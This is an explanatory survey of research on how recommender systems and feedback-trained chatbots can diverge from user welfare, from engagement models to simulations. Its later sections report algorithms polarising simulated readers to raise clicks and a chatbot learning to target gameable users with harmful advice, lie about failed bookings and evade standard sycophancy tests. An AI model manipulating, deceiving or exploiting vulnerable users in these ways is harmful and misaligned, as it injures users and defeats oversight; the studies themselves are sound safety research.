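Suppose v₀ = 3, b = 0.1, and people watch 5 items of the best content, which is worth about 10 to them. If a is 0.05, the loss is at most about 1.2. If a is 0.9, the upper bound on the loss is about 29, which guarantees nothing because the user can lose only about 10.

The condition on value matters because engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when nobody acts on impulse. Suppose someone wants to repair a tap. A concise course with a value of 3 and a span of 0.5 takes 2 videos and gives a utility of 4. A padded course with a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.8 takes 5 videos and gives a utility of 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value, as the padded course does.

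Moreishness can do some good if it comes with value, as in a gripping documentary. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, and the other numbers stay the same. Utility then rises from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55, before falling to zero at about p = 0.94. Engagement rises throughout, so a platform that kept raising moreishness to increase engagement would make the service better for users at first and then worse.

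A platform cannot read p, q or v from its logs, but it can run tests whose results depend on them. If it interrupts a session with a break, a user who still wants to watch will carry on, while a hooked user gets a chance to leave. A break that sharply reduces viewing is therefore evidence of moreish content. Autoplay has the opposite effect, because it removes a chance for the deliberate self to take over. If autoplay raises the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Netflix customers watched 21 minutes less a day when researchers switched off autoplay, which by this reasoning is a sign of some moreishness, although a few of those customers were using Netflix to fall asleep.

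Longer sessions among a shrinking group of users suggest that the content has become more moreish rather than more valuable, because people with better things to do quit first.

### Temptation and the alternatives to watching

Kleinberg and colleagues trust the deliberate self to decide whether to open the app. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, let temptation influence that decision as well. In their model every option, on or off the platform, has some enrichment, which is what the user gains from it, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

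Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low λ describes someone who is easily tempted. The table uses λ = 0.25, which is typical of the paper's simulated users. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
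| Cat clips | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Reading a novel (off the platform) | 5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | −5 | 9 | 5.5 |

Suppose a user's alternative to the platform is the novel. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user watches it and gains 8. If it also recommends the cat clips, the user picks those and gains 1, which is less than the novel would have given, so the extra recommendation leaves the user worse off than having no platform. The possible harm has no limit, because however low an item's enrichment is, the item can still be tempting enough for the user to choose it. Under the usual assumption that people choose what is best for them, an extra item can't hurt, since they can ignore it.

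Kleinberg and colleagues find a similar danger in long menus. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, a menu of ten has a 65% chance of triggering one.

The same cat clips help a user whose alternative is gambling, which lowers this person's welfare by 5. They would choose gambling over the documentary, but they would choose the cat clips over gambling. The science show is better still, because it is just tempting enough for them to choose it over gambling, and it raises their welfare by 6. A student who should be revising for an exam may benefit most from recommendations that are less tempting than the textbook.

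Anwar and colleagues prove what a well-meaning platform should do if it knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. In each round it should recommend the item with the highest value of:

P(user picks the item) × enrichment of the item + P(user declines) × expected enrichment of the alternative

They tested this rule on 1,000 artificial users and 250 items. When the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by predicted clicks served users better than ranking by their ratings or by enrichment alone, because clickable items kept people away from worse alternatives. When the platform's items were more tempting and less enriching, ranking by clicks drew people away from better alternatives. The proposed rule did best in both cases, and again in a test based on real film ratings from the MovieLens website. But the simulated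 users in all these tests chose according to the formula that the rule assumes, and the researchers had to generate the click data for the MovieLens test themselves. The results therefore support the rule's mathematics more than its assumptions about how people choose.

### How far ahead a user must plan to retrain the feed

Users can also try to teach the algorithm their preferences by rejecting unwanted recommendations. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates the burden this places on them. In one of his examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener's deliberate self decides whether to accept each recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long to keep listening. The singer's songs hold the listener longer, so a platform that maximises listening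 time has an incentive to recommend them.

Refusing the songs tells the platform that this listener wants calm music, but the listener gives up whatever enjoyment the songs would have brought. The sacrifice is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead:

Rounds the user must look ahead > reward of the better item ÷ (reward of the better item − reward of the tempting item)

Suppose that a round of calm music is worth 10 to a listener and a round of the singer is worth 9. A listener who refuses the singer loses 9 now and gains 1 in every later round, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who plans more than 10 rounds ahead. If the singer were worth only 5, looking 2 rounds ahead would be enough. Listeners who don't plan that far ahead accept the singer every time, so the platform keeps playing her. This calculation applies when so many listeners want the singer that the platform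 plays her by default. If enough listeners want calm music, the platform plays it without anyone having to refuse the singer.

A button that costs the user a little effort makes the lesson cheaper. Suppose that pressing it costs 0.5, and that the singer holds listeners twice as long as calm music does. A listener can now press the button and still accept the singer almost half the time, because at that rate her songs earn the platform no more listening than calm music would. The listener keeps about 4.5 of the 9, less 0.5 for the click. Teaching the platform now costs 5 instead of 9, and the planning horizon falls from 10 rounds to 6:

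Rounds the user must look ahead > (10 − (9 × ½ − 0.5)) ÷ (10 − 9) = 6

Clicking the button works because it lets users signal what they want separately from what they listen to. A fan of the singer has no reason to click it, so anyone who does probably wants something else. The "not interested" button on X provides this kind of signal.

Shirali assumes that the algorithm starts with an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, and so interprets a refusal or a click correctly. If a real system needed several refusals before it changed its recommendations, users would have to be more patient. They would also have to know what they want at the start of a session, and the same listener may want to hear the singer again that evening.

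### Leaving out something people care about

A ranking formula can also go wrong by leaving out things that matter to users, even when they have no trouble controlling themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a system that uses limited resources to improve some of the things people care about, while its objective omits the others. Their example is a recommender whose designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

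The table follows such a system from an invented starting point with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early gains | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

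Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement quality start low and are easy to improve. It then falls below its starting level while the proxy keeps rising. Utility here includes the company's revenue, so the last column overstates how well viewers fare.

The loss in this example stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns cases where lowering one attribute always makes room for more of another. For example, suppose x is the pleasure of watching and y is sleep, both measured from a normal level of zero. The two compete for the same hours, so x + y cannot exceed 0. Suppose also that utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each further drop in x or y lowers utility by more than the last. At x = 0 and y = 0, utility is −2. A system that maximises x alone moves to x = 3 and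 y = −3, where utility is about −20, then to x = 5 and y = −5, where it is about −148, and utility keeps falling without limit.

The proof shows that no acceptable state maximises the proxy score. A state counts as acceptable if its utility is at least some chosen level, such as −20. If the acceptable states form a closed and bounded set, one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the system can raise its score further by slightly reducing an attribute that the proxy omits and using the freed resources to increase one that it counts. The highest scores therefore lie outside the set, and a system that keeps improving its score must eventually leave the set for good. The same reasoning works for −200 or any other level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

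These assumptions exaggerate what a recommender can do. Sleep can't fall below zero hours, and users who are miserable enough may delete the app. The theorem also assumes that the company never changes the proxy, but X revises its weights every few weeks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can prevent the decline if people keep updating the proxy to count whatever currently matters most to them, and if the system makes changes slowly and wastes nothing between updates. Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing attributes the proxy omits. Both remedies require someone to observe the omitted attributes, and a platform that logs only behaviour can't observe its users' sleep or well-being.

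*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) finds the same rise and fall for AI systems far more capable than a feed. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is harmless because it is incompetent, and all-out pursuit of a fixed, imperfect objective ends in catastrophe. But a limited amount of optimisation can do better than random behaviour, even when the objective contains very little information about what people want. A feed controls too little of the world for the catastrophe result to apply, but the result about limited optimisation means that an engagement metric can be badly incomplete and still produce real improvements at first.

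### Creators who invest in quality and in tricks

The models so far take the available content as given. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators decide what to make once they know how the platform ranks. Each creator chooses how much quality to put into a post and how many tricks, such as a sensational headline. In the simplest version:

User's utility = baseline + quality − tricks ÷ tolerance

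Engagement score = quality + tricks

Creator's cost = quality + g × tricks, where g is less than 1

The platform shows the post with the highest score among those the user would accept, which are the posts with a utility of at least zero. Each creator receives 1 if their post is shown and 0 otherwise, minus the effort they made. Since g is less than 1, raising the score with tricks takes less effort than raising it with quality.

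The next table gives the average result for two creators when the baseline and the tolerance are both 1. The values follow from the paper's formulas for the equilibrium, where neither creator can gain by changing strategy.

| How the platform ranks | Quality of the post shown | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| At random among acceptable posts | 0 | 1 |
| By engagement, tricks half as costly as quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
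| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 0 |
| By quality alone | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When the platform picks posts at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so both creators make basic posts without manipulative tricks. When it ranks by engagement and tricks take no effort, creators add them until any more would make the user leave. Users tolerate more tricks in a higher-quality post, so the best posts are also the most manipulative, and the user gains nothing from the extra quality. Ranking by quality would be far better, but platforms usually can't observe quality directly.

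In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance and the baseline is positive, ranking by engagement always leaves users worse off than random selection. If the baseline is zero or negative, user welfare is zero under both methods. When tolerance varies between users, ranking by engagement can leave them better or worse off than random selection.

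The model is also relevant to the debate about publishing ranking formulas. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that publication could help people game Twitter's ranking. Immorlica and colleagues argue that it may improve quality, because creators who know the formula spend less effort working out how to game it. In the table, quality rises from 0.14 to 0.67 when tricks take no effort, but the user's utility falls from 0.08 to 0.

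An ordinary A/B test would miss most of this because it compares two rankings of the same catalogue over a few weeks, while creators respond to whatever ranking most of their audience sees. When users differ widely in tolerance, creators split up to serve small groups and invest little in quality, so ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would.

The researchers looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They used a tweet's anger as a measure of tricks and its likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the feeds that Twitter ranked by engagement. The correlation was close to zero for non-political tweets in chronological feeds. This is weak support for the prediction, because anger may itself attract likes, which would make them a poor measure of quality.

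### A Netflix engineer's objection

In an online discussion of this subject, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender objected that the Netflix and YouTube systems are already "aligned" with their users' interests in a basic sense, because people would certainly rather have their recommendations than a random selection. The engineer was also unsure how to measure alignment and, without a measurement, couldn't tell whether efforts to improve it were working.

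Recommendations very probably serve users better than random selections from today's catalogues. A random selection from YouTube would consist mostly of videos that the viewer has no interest in. Recommendations have also outperformed a much stronger baseline. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on recommending places to go, cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial welfare gains over a list of bestsellers, though some users gained much more than others. Economists normally infer such gains from what people choose, so the finding is most convincing where people's choices reflect what they want.

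But a system can be better for users than a random feed and still give them only a small part of the benefit it could. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, when moreishness is 0.9, the user gains 1 from a session that could have been worth 10, and would still prefer it to a dull random feed. Another alternative is not using the app. The user who gave up a novel for cat clips might prefer those clips to a random video and still have been better off reading the novel.

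Immorlica and colleagues' result doesn't refute the engineer's claim either. Their random selection excludes everything the user would reject, and it leaves creators with no reason to use tricks. Netflix couldn't reproduce those conditions by shuffling its homepage. Netflix also chooses and pays for its catalogue, so the model is a better fit for YouTube and TikTok, where anyone can upload a video and compete for views.

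The models define welfare as the expected utility of the deliberate self, or as the enrichment that people get from what they actually watch, and neither can be read from usage logs. A company can still learn whether a particular change helps users without knowing their total welfare. If it can establish that a rise in viewing came from moreishness, by adding breaks or by counting how many people still open the app, it has a reason to reverse the change.

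The engineer also noted that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not hours of viewing, so it should do well by giving people what they are willing to pay for. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, subscribing is a decision of the deliberate self, and a company that depends on it has to keep utility above zero. This protects users, though less so on a platform that earns advertising revenue from every extra item. But a subscriber whose gain has fallen from 10 to 1 may still renew. A subscription company also faces the same temptation as any other if it treats hours watched as evidence that people are satisfied, as Netflix did in a study of its own recommender.

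The engineer thought it unclear what a company should conclude if it recommends what people say they want and more of them cancel. Anwar and colleagues offer an answer, which they illustrate with an example from one of their own lives. One author ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* when Netflix still mailed DVDs, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. The author did want to see the film, but at home kept choosing more tempting options. In such a case, cancellations would mean that recommending worthy things isn't enough to get people to watch them, and the company would do better to recommend something both enriching and tempting enough that people choose it.

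The engineer's experience suggests that remedies that rely on users may not work well. Only a small fraction of Netflix customers rate anything, and controls often fail because people don't use them. Shirali's remedy, a click that takes effort, shortens the planning horizon only for people who press the button.

However, a platform may be able to help users without losing much engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a system that repeatedly suggests items to a user and adapts as it goes. The policy that maximised engagement gave users much less utility than they could have had, but another policy achieved close to the best possible utility with only a tiny loss of engagement.

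## Simulation experiments in which systems learn to change or exploit their users

If recommendations can change what people want, an algorithm can raise engagement by making its users easier to please. To see whether ordinary learning algorithms would arrive at this strategy, researchers have trained them on artificial users who react to what they see. The algorithm didn't need to plan ahead to recommend Clip B, which injured people, because the extra minutes came in the same session. Most of the experiments below concern recommendations that increase engagement later, such as an unpopular article that makes a reader more likely to click on the next ten.

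### Predictions that change what they predict

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing who uses the service or what its users like. Inflammatory news may drive moderate readers away, and people tend to find a false story more believable if they have seen it before. Both changes can make clicks easier to predict, so a system judged on accuracy can score better without learning anything more about its original users.

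The shift can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by making crashes rarer. It can also happen by accident, as it did after the bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues studied.

An algorithm that learns only to predict the next click normally behaves as if it could not influence users, because nothing in its training links a recommendation to how predictable the user later becomes. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to influence users "hidden" in this case. To find out what would reveal this incentive, they built tiny environments, called unit tests, each with exactly one way to cheat.

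In one test, a program repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A program that always cooperates averages 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. But the designers want a program that maximises only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation here represents the unwanted behaviour of giving up a click now to have a user who clicks more readily later.

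A simple reinforcement learning algorithm that gave future rewards no weight passed the test, almost never learning to cooperate. The researchers then added meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another. They used population-based training, which runs many copies of the program side by side. It regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth, then slightly varies every program's settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate.

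Suppose that nearly all the copies defect and score −0.5, while one happens to cooperate most of the time. When the outer process compares the copies, that one scores about 0 because its own previous move left it in a better position, so the outer process duplicates it. Selection therefore favours copies whose past moves raised their current scores, even though no copy optimises for anything beyond the current round.

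Systems can also fail without meta-learning. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, failed in three of five runs even when it gave future rewards no weight, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. When a program tends to repeat its moves, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimates then wrongly rate cooperating as at least as good as defecting.

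In the other unit test, a program had to guess two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Here too, the basic algorithm passed and population-based training often led to failure.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round. A program that cooperates then improves the next program's position instead of its own, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In both tests, context swapping brought bad behaviour close to the level without meta-learning. However, with only ten programs and the shortest interval, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

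The researchers then simulated a news service. Each type of user had a set of interests and a loyalty level that determined how often they visited. Putting an article in the top position always increased the user's interest in its topic, and loyalty rose or fell depending on how interesting the user found the article. The researchers trained 20 small neural networks to predict clicks, using population-based training that scored them on accuracy.

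Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. Population-based training increased drift only among networks with accuracy above 60%, and it reduced drift among weaker ones. Context swapping did not work well in this environment.

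The researchers programmed the drift into the simulation, so it proves nothing about real readers. They found that the drift can grow when engineers change only the training procedure, not the metric. A company that began tuning its recommender automatically could therefore get a system that influences users more, even if nobody had changed the objective.

### User tampering and how to read it in a diagram

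In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied algorithms designed to plan ahead. They define user tampering as raising long-run engagement by changing the user instead of serving the user's existing interests. They identify it using a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what.

In such a diagram, squares represent the algorithm's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing affects another. A dashed arrow into a square marks information the algorithm has when it decides. The algorithm could raise its reward by changing anything whose circle lies on a path of arrows from a square to a diamond, provided it can push that thing in the right direction.

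The diagram of a feed contains two important kinds of path:

Recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

Recommendation → user's later interests → later recorded clicks → later reward

Designers intend the path that runs only through recorded clicks, since a good recommendation gets a click, but the path through the user's interests makes user tampering possible.

The diagram needs a separate circle for the user's interests, even though the platform never records them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice likes politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their logs are identical, yet Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics.

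A path in the diagram shows that tampering with users could raise an algorithm's score, but not that the algorithm will learn to do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a stricter definition, under which an algorithm exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's interests. An experimenter can simulate that world, but a platform can't make the comparison because it can't switch off its influence on real people.

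Drawing the diagram also requires judgement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that it is often unclear what should count as a separate circle, because a person's preferences and beliefs are hard to distinguish.

### An algorithm that polarises its users

To test whether an algorithm would try to get more clicks by changing users' interests, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The algorithm receives a reward of 1 for each click. There are five users, ranging from "strong left" to "strong right". The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other article.

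In the simulation, when a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises, up to a maximum of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. The researchers based this rule on studies that found exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

Suppose that each right-wing article multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.2 (an invented figure). A feed that recommends only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. A feed that starts with four right-wing articles does much better:

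30 × 0.40 = 12 clicks

4 × 0.10 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning algorithm on these users and then ran it 10,000 times with each of them. They chose basic Q-learning over the neural-network version used in industry because it provably converges on the best strategy. If the algorithm hadn't tampered with users, that would have meant tampering wouldn't have increased its reward.

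The algorithm tampered with four of the five users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles to left-wing users, which revealed their leanings. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist's preferences could not change, and the algorithm recommended centrist articles to that user. It used the same three stages on users it had not been trained on.

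A cruder policy earned similarly high rewards without tampering. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It polarised users too, but only through the few opposing articles it happened to show. Q-learning nevertheless settled on deliberate polarisation each time the researchers retrained it. A company in this position could have had almost the same engagement with less influence on its users, but the reward would not have favoured that choice.

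### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Researchers had already proposed remedies for reward tampering, a similar-looking problem in which a system interferes with the process that calculates its own reward. Changing a user might seem to be an example, because the user's reaction determines the recommender's reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that tampering with users and tampering with the reward have different causes. A recommender's reward is a fixed rule, such as 1 for a click. The system changes the user, who is part of the world that the rule measures, without changing the rule.

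Several of the proposed remedies assume uninformativity, which means that the hidden quantity that defines the reward, here the user's true interests, has no effect on what the system observes next. Recommenders don't meet this assumption, because they observe clicks, which users' interests determine. Engineers could satisfy it by hiding users' responses from the system, but the system could not then learn what anyone likes.

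Another remedy that can work in principle is for the company to model a user's initial preferences, then reward the recommender according to how the user would have responded with those preferences. Changing the user's preferences then doesn't increase the reward. But if someone becomes interested in politics through a friend, a system still using the old model will keep withholding political articles that this person now wants. To update the model fairly, the company would have to distinguish changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

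### Safe shifts as a limit on influence

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to make that distinction in practice. They proposed that a company should predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change users, and then penalise changes that the company has no reason to trust.

The researchers first train a neural network as a user model, using records of which lists of items people saw and what they chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences from this history, and the researchers check the estimate against the user's next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it recommend items to the user model, add the model's choice to the history and repeat.

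The researchers then name two "safe shifts", changes in preference that they don't expect to be harmful. One is no change, and the other is the "natural" change, which they approximate by how users' preferences would develop under random recommendations. They score each chosen item against three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the user's initial ones, and those the user would have had after random recommendations. A recommender trained with the penalty maximises the sum of the three scores.

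In the simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle, and an item is more engaging the closer it lies to that direction. Users start near 130 degrees. They choose less randomly in some regions of the circle than in others, so the system can get more engagement from them there. They also adapt, moving towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, both with a one-step horizon and over the whole session. The table gives the average totals when the algorithms trained directly on the simulated users.

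| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but it also drove users into one small region of the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The one-step recommender, with its shorter horizon, pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

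With the penalty, the long-term system kept users much closer to both safe shifts. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight. The improvement in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because only the penalised systems were trained on that sum.

A real company would have to train and test on the learned model instead of on people's actual preferences. When the researchers did this, the penalty lowered true engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, and raised the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the harmful one's sum, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. A company that used such a model as a safety check might therefore pick the better of two systems but underestimate how much the worse one would change people.

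### Retention as a reward

In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) set out to test retention (whether users keep coming back) as a reward in a simulated social network where the recommender suggests people instead of posts.

Each user is either a cooperator or a defector, and plays the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Anyone connected to a defector may ask the recommender for a replacement. Carvalho used PPO to train some recommenders to maximise the number of these requests, and others to maximise the number of cooperators at the end.

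The systems that maximised requests left few cooperators, except in a network of 30 users, where about half cooperated. A user whose neighbours all cooperate has no reason to ask for new ones, so a recommender rewarded for requests does better when it keeps people dissatisfied.

But the number of requests is a poor measure of retention, because users in the simulation can't quit. Carvalho notes that real people would stop using a recommender if it were bad enough. The experiment therefore provides evidence about harm that makes people need the service more, but little about whether companies should reward return visits.

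Carvalho's remedy was competition between recommenders. In networks of 1,000 users, each user could copy a more successful neighbour's choice of recommender. Training took too much computation at this size, so two simple rules replaced the trained systems. One stood in for the engagement maximiser by suggesting random users, and the other suggested random cooperators.

When everyone used the engagement substitute, 6% of users ended up cooperating. When 10% of users started with the cooperator-only recommender instead, that recommender spread to more than half the network and 47% of users ended up cooperating. This mixed network also produced about 418,000 requests, nearly six times as many as the engagement substitute alone. A high number of requests accompanied a fairly good outcome in one setting and a bad one in another, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of how users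 fare.

### A chatbot that singles out 2% of its users

The experiments so far represented each user with a few numbers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead used language models to play users who write and rate messages. Their system was a chatbot rather than a recommender, but it learned from user feedback, as recommenders do. The results show how such training can lead a system to single out a small group of users.

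In the study's therapy-like part, simulated users described problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Another model wrote their life histories and opening messages. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, played the chatbot and gave one reply, which a second copy rated from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They updated the chatbot with KTO, a method that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad, and repeated the process with new conversations.

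When every user rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their bad habits, it learned to do so within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell, and the chatbot called the plan clever.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies and still treated nearly everyone else properly.

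A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose a gameable user rates an honest reply 4 and a harmful one 9, while other users rate the honest reply 8 and the harmful one 2.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating with 2% gameable |
|---|---|
| Honest to everyone | 7.92 |
| Harmful to everyone | 2.14 |
| Harmful to the gameable 2%, honest to the rest | 8.02 |

Harming everyone would sharply lower the average rating, but harming only the gameable 2% gives the highest average. This is true however small the group is, although a smaller group gives a smaller gain. The table assumes that the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. If it is unsure, a harmful reply raises the expected rating only when the chance that the user is gameable exceeds 6 in 11, or about 55%.

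The researchers tested how much information the chatbot needed to target gameable users, who made up half of each group. In one version, the only clue was that gameable users' favourite colour was red and the others' was blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and learned faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out who was gameable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users. Its uncertainty also led it to behave harmfully in 20% of conversations with the others, who gave it no reward.

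Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, did not detect the problem. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored about the same on these tests as before. The tests don't include the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in one setting it produced a subtler fault. A chatbot that had learned to lie about failed ticket bookings stopped lying but began to talk people out of booking.

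### What carries over from chatbots to recommenders

A recommender can only choose from existing items, whereas a chatbot can compose a flattering argument for a particular person. The recommender can therefore harm a susceptible user only if its catalogue contains something harmful to them. It must also infer susceptibility from viewing, searches and similar data, because it has no written life history to read. A user can add to watch time without approving of what they watch, but a high rating requires approval.

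The arithmetic of targeting is the same for both, as in the example of clip B and the 3% of viewers at risk. Williams and colleagues add evidence that a learning algorithm can find such a group by itself, using clues with no obvious connection to vulnerability. Their results on testing probably carry over too, because what happens to 2% of users barely changes an average over all of them.

The therapy conversations do not show lasting changes in what people want, since each had only one reply. The researchers call the result "feedback gaming" rather than tampering because the chatbot exploited weaknesses that users already had. Training over as many as ten steps added little harm, apparently because the training became unstable.

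### Weaknesses that the experimenters put there

All five experiments gave their simulated users a weakness and rewarded the system for finding it. In one, left-wing readers became more partisan after reading right-wing articles because a line of code multiplied their click rate. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the incentive to manipulate users would lead a reinforcement learning system to do so, and that real settings may differ. Williams and colleagues instructed a language model to behave like someone easily persuaded. These experiments don't measure how many real people have such weaknesses.

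We can still learn something about algorithms from these simulations. Nobody programmed Q-learning to profile users, polarise them and then exploit the polarisation, and the chatbot started with safety training against the behaviour it later learned. If exploiting a weakness in a platform's users raises the metric, ordinary training may produce a system that does so.

Real users may also resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled people who know that content influences them and consume less of it. These users could prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still benefit from the platform. But this strategy protects only people who notice the influence and can stop watching.

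Susceptibility to manipulation may not be a permanent trait. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance with manipulative chatbot messages depended on how the messages were framed. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which persisted a week later. If susceptibility is not permanent, the group at risk changes from day to day. A company could not protect people by making a single list of vulnerable users, and a recommender would need recent data to target them.

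None of the five experiments appears to have a published replication from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), measures how language models affect the beliefs and decisions of people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. It can show how well a model manipulates people, but not whether training on their feedback taught the model to do so.

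### How far ahead real recommenders look

User tampering requires an algorithm whose reward depends on what a user does later. If platforms optimised only for the next click, the polarising strategy would always score poorly, because it begins with articles that few people want.

Some platforms use recommenders that plan beyond the next step, though often not very far. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video service that compared reinforcement learning with a system that optimized only for the next step. With reinforcement learning, the number of videos watched rose by 8.85%, and the number watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. But the reinforcement learning system planned only to the end of the session, which leaves little time to change anyone's tastes.

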